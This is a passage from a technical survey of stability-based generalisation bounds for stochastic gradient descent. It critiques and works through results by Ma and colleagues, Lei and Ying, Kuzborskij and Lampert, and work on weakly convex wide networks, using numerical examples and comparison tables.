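The requirement on a also makes the bound large. Ma and colleagues take ℓ₀ to be the smallest expected loss on the sphere, which is at most M, so q is at least 4. Homogeneity implies that L is at least HM. For H = 3, T = 500,000 and n = 50,000, the best burn-in cutoff is then at least 68,000 steps, which exceeds n, so the bound is vacuous after ten passes for any values of L, β and M. The bound of 0.033 above requires a much smaller a than the argument for 1/√t steps allows.

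The ResNet-18 comparison described earlier is evidence that steps of order 1/√t train better than steps of order 1/t. But its published curves show only accuracy, not the distance between twin runs or the gap on the sphere. In another experiment with a three-layer ReLU network, Ma and colleagues tried steps proportional to 1/(t‖wₜ‖), the rule the theory uses for H = 3. These steps reached about the same training accuracy as 1/√t steps, and both did better than 1/t steps.

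Ma and colleagues also prove that their steps can reduce the training loss at a polynomial rate, compared with a logarithmic rate for 1/t steps. But this theorem cannot apply to their main loss. It assumes a PL condition, ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ(f − min f) on the sphere, with μ above 4H²M. Where an example's loss is largest on the sphere, the gradient points straight outwards and has norm H times that loss. Since the minimum loss is zero, μ can be at most H²M/2, an eighth of the required threshold. The paper's worked example uses a different loss but also fails the condition, because its μ is about 19.7 and the theorem requires more than 101.

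### Label noise and shrinking weights

Ma and colleagues assume noisy labels so that no direction has zero expected loss, and they require the training loss to stay above half of the smallest expected loss, ℓ₀. Some such requirement is unavoidable, because if the training loss falls below ℓ₀/2, the gap between expected and training loss is more than ℓ₀/2, and no valid bound on the gap can be smaller than that. The requirement excludes networks that fit their noisy labels closely.

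However, label noise doesn't make the smallest expected loss positive in a network with two or more trainable layers. If the last layer is zero and the other layers have a combined norm of one, the parameters are still on the unit sphere, but the output is zero for every input, and so is the loss. The assumption as stated therefore fails for the multilayer networks the theorem is meant to cover.

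A weaker condition is enough for the argument for shrinking weights: the training loss on the sphere must stay above some positive number during the run. Whether it does depends on the starting weights. In a ReLU network without normalised layers, the loss is 1-homogeneous in each layer separately, so with small steps the squared norms of all layers fall by equal amounts. If three layers start with squared norms of 1, 1 and ½, training pushes the third towards zero while the other two stay above ½. The direction of the weights then approaches one where the network outputs zero, the total weight norm stays above 1, and αₜ remains of order 1/t. Steps of order 1/√t can continue indefinitely only if the layers' norms start, and stay, almost exactly equal.

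Normalised layers cause a similar problem. To keep H = 3 in a deeper network, Ma and colleagues divide the weights of the earlier layers by their norms. The gradient for a normalised layer is perpendicular to its weights, so an SGD step never reduces the layer's norm. The total norm therefore can't shrink like 1/√t.

Normalisation also makes L infinite on the sphere. For example, a network could multiply its input by a·b₁/‖b‖, where b has two components. At b = (0, 0.001) and a ≈ 1, the gradient norm is about 1,000, and it grows without limit as b shrinks.

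### Kinks and the version without a Lipschitz assumption

The kink constant κ has a large effect because the bound multiplies it by n. In the example with a = 1/26, κ = 0.01 raises the bound from 0.033 to 0.43, and κ = 0.1 makes it vacuous. If the gradient jumps by J at a kink, κ must be at least J/2, since the gradient of a smooth function can't jump. With this loss, even a chain of three weights with output w₁w₂w₃x has a kink where the output changes sign. At w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, w₃ = 0 and x = 1, the jump is ½, so κ is at least ¼.

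The size of this jump doesn't depend on the number of examples, n. Ma and colleagues' bound goes to zero over several passes only if κ shrinks as n grows. If κ is fixed, the bound goes to zero only if the number of steps grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n, training stops before completing one pass.

Their version without a Lipschitz assumption requires κ = 0. It uses an average over datasets adapted from Lei and Ying's on-average model stability, and it bounds gradients by the loss instead of by L. The gap on the sphere is then of order

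(1 + T/n)^(1/(q′+3)) · T^(q′/(q′+3)) / n^((q′+2)/(q′+3)), with q′ = 2a(2HM + β)

A smooth loss on the sphere already has bounded gradients if the inputs are bounded, so the main gain is a better rate. The number of steps can grow almost as fast as n^(1+2/(q′+1)), compared with n^(1+1/q) in the version that uses L. For H = 3, M = 1, β = 100 and a = 0.05, the exponents are 1.17 and 1.10, respectively.

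To remove the kinks, Ma and colleagues suggest squaring both the ReLU activations and the loss. For a network with two trainable layers, this raises the loss's degree of homogeneity, H, to 6, and the formula then gives average steps that grow in proportion to t instead of shrinking like 1/√t.

### Loss on the sphere and classification error

All these bounds concern the loss at the direction v, not at the trained weights w. The loss at w equals the loss at v multiplied by ‖w‖^H. If the squared norm has fallen to 1/500,000 and H = 3, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the gap at w would be tiny even for a network that had learned nothing. Evaluating the loss on the sphere avoids this problem and doesn't change any predicted labels.

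A small gap in this loss doesn't imply a small gap in classification error. The hinge loss max(1 − yΦ, 0) is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate, but Ma and colleagues' loss can be arbitrarily close to zero on a wrong prediction. A network whose outputs on the sphere are all below 0.001 in magnitude has a gap of at most 0.001 in this loss, even if it classifies every training example correctly and does no better than chance on new ones.

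## Replacing worst-case constants with averages over the data

The repairs in the previous section change the training procedure. We can also keep plain SGD and change the proof, replacing worst-case constants with averages over the data. Lei and Ying replace the gradient bound L with the training loss along the run. Kuzborskij and Lampert replace the worst-case curvature β with the expected curvature at the starting point. Both results concern the expected gap and still assume some global constants.

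### Small losses have small gradients

Suppose a loss is never negative and has a global smoothness constant β. Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above its tangent:

f(v) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (β/2)‖v − w‖²

Let v = w − ∇f(w)/β, which is a gradient step of size 1/β. The right-hand side becomes f(w) − ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2β). Since f(v) can't be below zero,

‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2β·f(w)

This is the self-bounding property. If the slope were steep where the loss is low, the loss would fall below zero before the slope could flatten. For linear regression on a single example, where β = ‖x‖², the two sides of the inequality are equal.

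A β-smooth loss between 0 and M therefore always has a finite Lipschitz constant L = √(2βM). For β = 10 and M = 1, L is about 4.5. Where the loss is only 0.0001, the gradient norm is at most 0.045, but a bound based on L still uses 4.5.

The proof of the self-bounding property needs β to hold along the whole step from w to v, so a local β isn't always enough. For example, a loss equal to w for 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 has β = 0 on that interval, so the property would require its gradient there to be 0, but the gradient is 1. Projecting the parameters onto a ball supplies a local β but doesn't guarantee the property near the edge of the ball, where the step to v may leave it.

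### Removing L

Lei and Ying replace L both in the updates on the differing example and in the conversion of distance into loss.

Start with the conversion. By the identity in the first section, with the names of zᵢ and zᵢ′ swapped, the expected gap is the average of f(A(Sⁱ); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ). The smoothness inequality around A(S) bounds each term by

‖A(Sⁱ) − A(S)‖ · ‖∇f(A(S); zᵢ)‖ + (β/2)‖A(Sⁱ) − A(S)‖²

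The gradient here is at an example that A(S) was trained on, so the self-bounding property bounds it by a training loss. Let F be the expected training loss of the final model and ε² the average squared distance between the trained parameters. For every λ > 0,

gap ≤ (β/λ)·F + ((β + λ)/2)·ε²

The best choice, λ = √(2βF)/ε, gives the bound βε²/2 + ε√(2βF) from the first section. This step does not use convexity.

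For the updates, consider a step t that draws position i. It adds at most

αₜ√(2β) · (√f(wₜ₋₁; zᵢ) + √f(w′ₜ₋₁; zᵢ′))

to the distance between the runs. The two square roots have the same average, because each run meets an example from its own training set. Averaging over all positions i then turns the individual losses into the training loss. Write Fₜ for the expected training loss of wₜ. If the loss is convex and every step size is at most 2/β, shared updates don't push the runs apart, and

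average of δ_T ≤ (2√(2β)/n) Σₜ αₜ√Fₜ₋₁

This has the same form as the earlier bound 2L Σₜ αₜ/n, with √(2βFₜ₋₁) in place of L at each step. The squared distance needs a little more care, because squaring produces a cross term between the old distance and the new addition. Lei and Ying split this term with a free parameter, and a suitable choice gives

ε² ≤ (8eβ/n)(1 + T/n) Σₜ αₜ²Fₜ₋₁

where e ≈ 2.718. Both formulas assume independent draws. In the first pass over shuffled data, the run has never seen the example it draws, so the expected loss takes the place of the training loss.

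### The fast rate

These bounds give faster rates for the excess loss, which is the trained model's expected loss minus the best achievable expected loss. Let A be the sum of the step sizes. For convex losses, the stability bound with L contributes a term of order L²A/n, and incomplete training contributes one of order 1/A. Their sum is smallest when A is of order √n, which gives a bound of order 1/√n on the excess loss, even if some parameter vector w* fits every example perfectly.

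The version with training losses can exploit a perfect fit. If w* has zero loss, training starts at 0 and the step size is a constant α ≤ 1/(2β), Lei and Ying's optimisation lemma gives

Σₜ α²Fₜ₋₁ ≤ α‖w*‖²

for a run of any length. After about n steps, ε² and the training loss of the averaged parameters are both of order 1/n, and so are the gap and the excess loss. If no w* fits perfectly, steps proportional to 1/√T still give the usual rate of 1/√n.

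The loss in these bounds is the full training loss. One can subtract each example's own minimum loss, since subtracting a constant changes neither the gradients nor the gap. But subtracting the minimum of the average loss is not generally valid. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* explains that this would imply a 1/n rate for all smooth convex problems, which contradicts a known lower bound of order 1/√n. With noisy labels, each example may be easy to fit alone while no single model fits them all, in which case the 1/n rate requires a further assumption.

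### Where β and convexity remain

| Result by Lei and Ying | Global β | Convexity | Global L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from training loss and squared distance | Yes | No | No |
| Stability from losses along the run | Yes | Every example | No |
| Rate of 1/n with a perfect fit | Yes | Every example | No |
| Nonconvex growth recursion | Yes | No | No |
| Stability when only the average loss is convex | Yes | Training loss only | Yes |

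The nonconvex recursion is

E[δₜ²] ≤ (1 + s/n)(1 + αₜβ)² E[δₜ₋₁²] + (8(1 + 1/s)β/n)·αₜ²Fₜ₋₁

for any s > 0, where the averages also run over positions i. It removes L but keeps the growth factor 1 + αₜβ, so the step sizes still have to shrink about as fast as 1/t. It also has no burn-in. In the earlier example with β = 10, steps of 0.1/t and ten passes over 50,000 examples, unrolling it with s = 0.1 bounds ε² by about 10⁸ times the training loss in the first few steps. A practical bound has to treat early draws separately, as the worked case below does.

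The last row of the table covers problems where individual losses may be nonconvex but the training loss is convex on every dataset. An example is a method for training a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones. The root mean square distance is then at most

4LC·(Σₜ αₜ)/n + 2L√(C Σₜ αₜ²/n), with C = (1 + β²α₁²)…(1 + β²α_T²)

For β = 10 and a constant step of 0.01, C exceeds 10²⁰⁰ after one pass over 50,000 examples. With steps of 1/(β√T), C is about e. So this theorem also restricts the step size severely, though much less than the general nonconvex bound does.

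### Hölder-continuous gradients

For convex losses, Lei and Ying also weaken smoothness to Hölder continuity:

‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖^ν, with 0 ≤ ν ≤ 1

Setting ν = 1 gives ordinary smoothness, while ν = 0 allows the gradient to jump by up to β, as it does for the hinge loss. The regression loss |⟨w, x⟩ − y|^1.5 has ν = ½. Its gradient is continuous, but its curvature is infinite where the prediction is exactly right.

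The self-bounding property becomes weaker, bounding the gradient norm by a constant times f^(ν/(1+ν)). At ν = 0 the exponent is zero, so a low loss no longer implies a small gradient. The bound on the squared distance also gains a term of order Σₜ αₜ^(2/(1−ν)), which doesn't shrink as n grows. With 50,000 steps of size 0.01, the sum is 5 for ν = 0 and 0.0005 for ν = ½. For ν of at least ½, about n steps are enough for an excess loss of order 1/√n. For ν below ½, it takes n^((2−ν)/(1+ν)) steps, which is n² for losses with kinks (ν = 0).

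This relaxation doesn't carry over to nonconvex losses. Without convexity, a shared step can increase the distance from δ to δ + αβδ^ν. If ν < 1, then however small the first difference was, the distance can grow to about ((1 − ν)βA)^(1/(1−ν)), where A is the sum of the remaining step sizes. The loss −|w| in the earlier section on kinks is an example with ν = 0.

### Momentum and decentralised training

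Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, from May 2026, extends the convex bound to the two standard forms, Polyak's and Nesterov's. It assumes non-negative, convex and β-smooth losses, independent draws and constant step sizes, but no L. For Polyak's form with momentum parameter θ, the result is

ε² ≤ (2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + T/((1 − θ)²n)) · (8eβα²/n) Σₜ Fₜ₋₁

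provided α ≤ (1 − θ)²/(β(1 + θ)(3 − θ)). For θ = 0.9 and β = 10, this limit is 0.00025. Because each gradient eventually moves the parameters by α/(1 − θ), the run behaves roughly like plain SGD with a step of 0.0025. At equal effective step sizes and equal training losses, the bound on the root mean square distance after one pass is about five times larger than without momentum.

The result is consistent with a known example in which full-batch Nesterov momentum is exponentially unstable on a smooth convex loss. That example concerns uniform stability and exact gradients, while the momentum paper averages over datasets and random draws.

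In decentralised SGD, several machines train on their own data and repeatedly average their parameters with those of their neighbours. *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm* (2023) assumes both a global L and a global β, as Hardt and colleagues do. Zeng and Lei (2025), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, remove L for convex smooth losses by using the training errors, and obtain fast rates when noise is low. They also cover nonsmooth problems. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) proves bounds that hold with high probability, but still assumes a Lipschitz loss and leaves the nonsmooth case open.

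### Curvature at the starting point

Kuzborskij and Lampert improve the part of the nonconvex proof that Lei and Ying leave unchanged, the spreading of twin runs by shared updates. They assume that the curvature itself changes at a limited rate:

‖∇²f(w; z) − ∇²f(v; z)‖ ≤ ρ‖w − v‖

When both runs draw the same example zₜ, the difference between their gradients is the average Hessian on the segment between the runs, multiplied by the difference between their parameters. If the runs are still near the starting point w₀, that Hessian is close to the one at w₀. The expansiveness of the update is therefore at most 1 + αₜξₜ, where

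ξₜ = ‖∇²f(w₀; zₜ)‖ + (ρ/2)(‖wₜ₋₁ − w₀‖ + ‖w′ₜ₋₁ − w₀‖)

The first term is the curvature at the start, and the second accounts for how far the runs have travelled.

Kuzborskij and Lampert bound the expected travel using the fact that gradient steps reduce the expected loss on average. The total reduction can't exceed R(w₀) − R*, where R(w₀) is the expected loss at the start and R* is the lowest possible expected loss. Gradient noise adds further travel, and they assume its variance along the run is at most σ². This argument requires a fresh example at every step, so it covers only a single pass over shuffled data.

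They also improve the burn-in term. If the differing example appears early, the difference in loss is at most the trained model's loss on a new example, which averages to its expected loss r. This replaces the largest possible loss M. With steps of c/t, the on-average stability, and therefore the expected gap, is at most

(1/n)(1 + 1/(cγ)) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (rT)^(cγ/(1+cγ))

Here γ is neither a stability parameter nor a strong convexity constant. Up to logarithmic factors, it is the smaller of β and

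E‖∇²f(w₀; z)‖ + ρ(cσ + √(c(R(w₀) − R*)))

The formula is Hardt and colleagues' bound with cγ in place of q = βc and rT in place of T. The proof gives 2cγ where the theorem has cγ, which matters when computing numerical values from the bound.

The theorem assumes all of the following:

- a loss between 0 and 1
- global constants L, β and ρ
- gradient variance of at most σ² along the run
- at most one pass over shuffled data
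- c no larger than 1/β or 1/(4(2β ln T)²).

Kuzborskij and Lampert give networks with sigmoid activations as an example where the loss has global L and β. But as with other multilayer networks, this fails once a trainable weight follows the sigmoid. The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has no global ρ either, because its curvature changes faster as the weights grow.

### The limit on c

The last condition is so strict that it removes the benefit of using γ. For β = 10 and one pass over 50,000 examples, c can be at most 0.0000053, so even worst-case growth is negligible (T^(βc) is only 1.0006). For L = r = 1, the formula gives 0.000004 with γ = 10 and 0.00004 with γ = 1, so a flatter starting point makes the bound larger. This happens because of the factor 1/(cγ), which comes from an integral estimate and is far too large for small exponents. Summing Hardt and colleagues' recursion directly, with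 the worst-case β and no burn-in, gives about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

The proof averages an exponential of the curvature over datasets, so it needs a small c to keep rare datasets with high curvature from dominating that average. In Kuzborskij and Lampert's MNIST experiment, c is more than a million times the limit implied by their estimate of β.

A cruder calculation keeps the main idea without this condition. The parameters can't move further than L Σₜ αₜ from w₀ on any dataset. Let β₀ be the largest curvature at w₀ over all examples. Every shared update has expansiveness at most 1 + αₜ(β₀ + ρL Σₜ αₜ), and the expression in parentheses can replace β in Theorem 3.12. In the example with L = 1, β = 10, c = 0.1 and ten passes, the parameters move at most 1.37. If β₀ = 2 and ρ = 1, the effective curvature is 3.4, and the bound falls from 0.013 to 0.00065. This version gives uniform stability and allows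 several passes, but it uses the largest curvature over examples instead of the expected one. The step sizes must also still shrink, because otherwise the distance term L Σₜ αₜ becomes large.

### Choosing an initialisation

Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using their bounds to choose between K candidate starting points, such as models trained on related tasks or several random initialisations. For convex losses, the candidate with the lowest training loss is best. Their convex theorem supports this with steps of c/√t, where c ≤ 1/β. For fixed L, it bounds stability by a term of order

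(√(c(R(w₀) − R*)) · T^(1/4) + cσ√T)/n

Without the second term, a full pass would give a rate of n^(−3/4) instead of n^(−1/2). A good starting point therefore helps mainly when the gradients have little noise.

For nonconvex losses, the score for a candidate w is

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇²f(w; zᵢ)‖ + √(training loss of w)

and lower is better. Power iteration estimates each Hessian norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, so there is no need to store the full matrix. Because the same data serve for selection and training, the guarantee includes a correction to the score of order (ln K/n)^(1/4), which is about 0.08 for ten candidates and 50,000 examples. Given the limit on c, this score is better seen as a heuristic for comparing starting points than as a source of guarantees for ordinary training.

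### The proposed improvement for nonconvex losses

Zhang and colleagues combine this local curvature with their own nonconvex argument. With ζ for the quantity called γ above and steps of b/t, their bound for shuffled data is

L²T^(ζb) / (ζn^(1+ζb))

For independent draws, they add a factor of 16 log n. They present the result as a polynomial improvement over Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound for a wide range of T. As noted earlier, the proof for shuffled data contains an error.

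Even a correct proof would gain little, because the shuffled-data theorem has a similar limit on b. With the numbers above and ζ = 10, the formula gives 0.000002 instead of 0.000004, and the direct sum is still about 800 times smaller. The version for independent draws lists only the condition b < 1, but it relies on a lemma that requires the stricter limit. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any data-dependent lower bound matches these results.

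### A worked case with low training loss

Consider linear regression with ‖x‖² ≤ 10, so β = 10. The labels are exactly ⟨w*, x⟩ for some w* of norm 1. SGD starts at 0, takes 50,000 steps of size 0.01 on independent draws from 50,000 examples, and returns the average of its parameters.

No step moves the parameters further from w*, because w* minimises the loss on every example. All runs therefore stay within distance 1 of w*. In that region the loss is at most 5 and the gradient norm is at most 10, so L = 10 holds without projection. The optimisation lemma bounds the average training loss over the run by ‖w*‖²/(αT) = 0.002. By convexity, the averaged parameters also have an expected training loss of at most 0.002.

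| Where the proof uses training loss instead of L | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.0 |
| In the updates only | 0.040 |
| In the updates and the final conversion | 0.0023 |

The last row comes from ε² ≤ 0.000087, and its bound is more than 400 times smaller than the bound that uses L throughout. This gain requires low training loss. If label noise kept the training loss at 0.5 during and after training, the same formulas would give a bound of about 0.57.

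A similar calculation is possible for a nonconvex loss, though it isn't a published theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1 with β = 10, steps of 0.1/t and ten passes over 50,000 independently drawn examples, the self-bounding property gives L = √20, and Theorem 3.12 then gives a bound of 0.057. The bound is smaller if training starts from a pretrained model and the expected training loss stays at or below 0.0001. Runs that draw the differing example in the first 250 steps then contribute at most 0.005, because the difference in loss is at most 1. For all other runs, the nonconvex recursion gives ε² ≤ 0.00026, and the gap inequality adds 0.002. The total is 0.007, an eightfold improvement. Most of that total comes from the early draws, and the calculation still relies on a global β and on steps that shrink like 1/t.

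## Showing that training stays where curvature is mild

The nonconvex bounds so far need steps that shrink about as fast as 1/t, because their growth factor contains β or something close to it. For some specific networks, a proof can relax this requirement by bounding how far the weights can move during training, bounding the curvature in that region, and using that curvature bound to track the distance between the twin runs. When steps are moderate, only negative curvature pushes the twin runs apart, and in a wide network the negative curvature is small.

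### Why wide networks are nearly convex

Take a network with m hidden units (m is now the width, not the batch size) and the activation φ = tanh:

Φ(w; x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ φ(⟨wₖ, x⟩)

Each output weight aₖ is 1 or −1 and stays fixed, so training changes only the vectors wₖ. Inputs satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ 1. For the logistic loss f = ln(1 + e^(−yΦ)), with f′ and f″ denoting derivatives with respect to the output Φ, the Hessian is

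f″ ∇Φ∇Φᵀ + f′ ∇²Φ

The first term never has negative curvature, and its norm is at most ¼ because f″ ≤ ¼ and ‖∇Φ‖² ≤ 1. In the second term, the hidden units don't interact, so ∇²Φ is block diagonal, with one block (aₖ/√m) φ″(⟨wₖ, x⟩) xxᵀ per unit. Its norm is the largest norm of any block, which is at most 0.77/√m because |φ″| ≤ 0.77. Since |f′| ≤ 1, the curvature of the loss is never below −0.77/√m.

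A loss is ε-weakly convex if its curvature is never below −ε. Here ε is 0.077 for 100 hidden units and 0.0044 for 30,000. The bound on positive curvature stays near ¼ at any width, so a wider network has a smaller ε but not a much smaller β. Both β and L (which is 1) hold globally in this example because no trainable layer follows another.

### From exponential growth to a modest factor

Richards and Rabbat (2021), in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*, showed that ε can replace β in the growth of the distance between twin runs. When ε holds everywhere, the argument is short. With H again the average Hessian on the segment between two points v and w, a gradient step turns v − w into (I − αH)(v − w). The eigenvalues of H lie between −ε and β, so those of I − αH lie between 1 − αβ and 1 + αε. If α ≤ 2/β, the expansiveness is at most 1 + αε, and the usual recursion gives

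uniform stability ≤ (2L²/(εn)) ((1 + αε)^T − 1)

This is the earlier exponential bound with ε in place of β. If αεT ≤ 1, it is at most 1.72 times the convex bound 2L²αT/n. It holds for full-batch gradient descent and SGD because the loss on each example is weakly convex.

Suppose n = 50,000, m = 30,000, the step size is constant at 0.01, and training runs until αT reaches 224, about √n. The bound is then 0.015, compared with 0.009 for a convex loss with the same L. If the recursion used β, the growth factor alone would exceed 10²⁴. However, keeping αεT below 1 requires a width m of at least (0.77αT)².

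Richards and Rabbat's main theorem is for full-batch gradient descent and assumes less about negative curvature. It bounds this curvature only at the points the two runs visit, and uses a global bound ρ on how fast curvature changes to cover the segment between those points. This adds a condition on the number of examples, n. With step sizes of order 1/t^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, the number of steps can grow in proportion to n.

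They also let both layers train. The interaction between the layers adds more negative curvature, but it is again of order 1/√m as long as the output weights stay bounded. Their theorem still assumes global L, β and ρ, which a network with two trainable layers lacks. With tanh and the logistic loss, local constants are enough, because no output weight can change by more than αT/√m on any dataset, so every run stays in a convex region where those constants hold.

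Nonconvexity also affects how fast the training loss falls, and it adds a term of order εαT to Richards and Rabbat's test-error bound. With αT = √n, keeping that term below 1/√n requires a width of order n². For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion units, ignoring constant factors.

### Squared loss and the distance travelled

For the squared loss ½(Φ − y)², f′ is the prediction error Φ − y, which isn't bounded by 1. The negative curvature can therefore be as large as 0.77|Φ − y|/√m, and the proof must show that the error stays moderate. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, do this by bounding the distance travelled. For α ≤ 1/β, each full-batch step lowers the training loss F by at least (α/2)‖∇F‖². The total decrease can't exceed F(w₀), so

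‖w_T − w₀‖ ≤ √(2αT · F(w₀))

Because ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ 1, the output changes by no more than the weights do. The prediction error is therefore at most of order √(αT), both along the two runs and on the segment between them, and ε is of order √(αT/m). Keeping αεT below a constant takes a width of order (αT)³. Using the self-bounding property in place of L, they bound the expected gap by a constant times

(αT/n)(1 + αT/n) × average training loss along the run

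Their bound on the training loss requires an even wider network. The proof compares the training run with a fixed set of good weights, and the nonconvexity adds an error of order (αT)^(3/2)/√m. To keep this error below 1/(αT), the width m must be at least of order (αT)⁵.

Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, reduced the requirement to (αT)³ by bounding both distances more tightly. Richards and Kuzborskij bound the distance between the twin runs by adding each run's distance from the start, but the runs share all but one example, so the distance between them is only of order (αT)^(3/2)/n. Similarly, if good weights lie within a fixed distance of the start and αT is of order √n, the run's expected squared distance from them stays bounded instead of growing with αT.

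With the theorems' constants included, the width needed for the gap bound falls from about 4 billion to 1.3 million for a tanh activation, n = 50,000, αT = 224 and a starting loss of ½.

Lei and colleagues also cover SGD, which is harder because every example's loss needs mild curvature, not just the average, and because the training loss can rise from one step to the next. Their proof works by induction. While the weights are within order √(αT) of the start, the curvature is mild, which keeps the next step within that distance too. The resulting bound on ε², the average squared distance between the trained weights, is Lei and Ying's convex bound from the previous section with 8e² in place of 8e. A nonconvex network therefore gets nearly the convex guarantee with a constant step size. SGD also reaches an excess loss of order 1/√n with about n gradient evaluations, compared with n^(3/2) for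 full-batch gradient descent.

### Logistic loss and curvature that fades

All these widths grow as a power of the training time. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, replaced the power with a logarithm by using a property of the logistic loss: |f′| is at most f itself. In the tanh example, this gives

curvature of F at w ≥ −(0.77/√m) · F(w)

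As the training loss falls, the negative curvature shrinks. The exponent in the growth factor is therefore of order (1/√m) Σₜ αF(wₜ) instead of αT/√m. If the network can fit the data easily, the sum grows only logarithmically with T.

Their main example of easy data uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes the linear approximation of a network around its starting weights. The data are NTK-separable with margin γ if some unit vector u satisfies y⟨∇Φ(w₀; x), u⟩ ≥ γ on every training example. Some weights within a distance of order log(T)/γ from the start then have a loss of 1/T, and Σₜ αF(wₜ) is at most of order (log(T)/γ)². The exponent stays bounded if the network's width is of order (log(T)/γ)⁴.

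The proof still has to bound the loss on the segment between the two runs, which neither run visits. Let P be the highest loss on the segment, and suppose it occurs between the endpoints. The slope along the segment is zero there, and the curvature along the segment is at least −κP, with κ = 0.77/√m. The loss at an endpoint a distance r away is therefore at least P(1 − κr²/2). If the runs are at most 1/√κ apart, P is at most twice the larger of the two endpoint losses. Low loss on both runs therefore implies mild curvature between them.

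After about n steps, the gap and the test loss are both of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms.

*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the argument to networks with D hidden layers, smooth activations and all layers trainable. With several layers, the curvature depends on how far the weights have moved. Within distance R of a random Gaussian start, the norm of ∇²Φ is of order R^(3D)/√m. The accumulated loss contributes another factor of R², so the exponent stays bounded if m is of order R^(6D+4), where R is again of order log(T)/γ. An induction shows that the weights stay within that distance throughout training. The rate also gains a factor exponential in depth, which comes from the size of the network's gradient at the start.

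The table leaves out constants, and the last two rows also leave out logarithms in the rate. D is the number of hidden layers. The rates are for the gap between the test loss and the best achievable loss, with a well-chosen stopping time.

| Result | Trained layers | Loss and algorithm | Width m | Longest training, αT | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Rabbat | Both of two for the gap, first for test error | Logistic and similar, full batch | (αT)² for the gap, n² for the rate | √m for the gap | 1/√n |
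| Richards and Kuzborskij | First of two | Squared, full batch | (αT)⁵ | m^(1/5) | 1/√n, or 1/n with a perfect fit |
| Lei and colleagues | First of two | Squared, full batch or SGD | (αT)³ | m^(1/3) | 1/√n, or 1/n with a perfect fit |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | First of two | Logistic, full batch | (log(T)/γ)⁴ | exp(γm^(1/4)) | 1/(γ²n) |
| Taheri and colleagues | All | Logistic, full batch | (log(T)/γ)^(6D+4) | exp(γm^(1/(6D+4))) | e^(O(D))/(γ²n) |

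### Whether the widths are realistic

A logarithmic width requirement can still be very large. For the tanh network, with initial outputs of at most 1 and T = n = 50,000, Taheri and Thrampoulidis's condition requires a width of at least 66 million divided by γ⁴, where γ is the margin and can't exceed 1. At γ = 0.5, that is about a billion units, and the gap bound is 0.32. At γ = 0.1, it is 660 billion units, and the gap bound is 7.9, well above the loss of 0.69 from always predicting 0. For noisy XOR data, where the label depends on two of d inputs, they prove a margin of only 1/(800d) with the softplus activation, so the width has to grow like d⁶.

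The deep version is further from practice. For two hidden layers, it requires a width of at least 4C(6R)¹⁶, where C is a constant that depends on depth. If C and R are both 1, that is about 10¹³ units per layer. Taheri and colleagues use a few hundred in their experiments, and they say that checking the condition is not feasible in general. With noisy labels, the required width is n^(3D+3), or n⁹ for two hidden layers.

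These are sufficient conditions, so a narrower network than they require may be just as stable. But someone who wants a proven bound for a given network has to meet them. The plain weak convexity bound is the easiest to use for moderate training times, because its constants are explicit and small.

### Deeper networks, transformers and ReLU

Part of the two-layer proof fails for three-layer networks. *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the upper bound on curvature then depends on the norm of the weights, and the argument that gradient steps barely push twin runs apart no longer works. Its three-layer results therefore require the output to be scaled down faster than 1/√m as the width m grows.

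Work from the past year extends the approach to other models and optimisers, still mostly near the starting weights:

- *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) covers networks that learn the functions on their connections. It uses on-average model stability and, for NTK-separable data, obtains a 1/n rate with a width polylogarithmic in n.
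- *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) proves uniform stability bounds for deep networks of finite width, but for a second-order method instead of SGD.
- *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) keeps a shallow transformer with several attention heads near its starting weights under an explicit width condition. It studies how training converges, which is only half of what a test-loss bound needs.

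Taheri and Thrampoulidis cite *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention* (2023) as a preliminary extension of their generalisation analysis to transformers. A stability bound for a deep transformer trained with ordinary SGD would have to control the curvature of many attention layers at once, and none of these results does that.

ReLU causes a different problem because its second derivative is zero away from the kink, so the Hessian formula wrongly gives no negative curvature from ∇²Φ. Richards and Kuzborskij say that extending their proof to ReLU appears difficult because the proof relies on the smallest Hessian eigenvalue. The results for smooth activations cover GELU and softplus, which are close in shape to ReLU.

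The strongest results for ReLU networks keep the first part of the strategy but drop the comparison of twin runs. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that so few units switch on or off near the starting weights that the network stays almost linear there. It then bounds the generalization gap using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in that region can match random labels. The resulting test loss is of order D⁶/(γ²n), up to logarithms, for a width of order D¹⁶/γ⁸. With ten hidden layers (D = 10) and γ = 0.1, that width is 10²⁴ units before constants and logarithms, while the smooth stability theorem requires 10⁶⁴.

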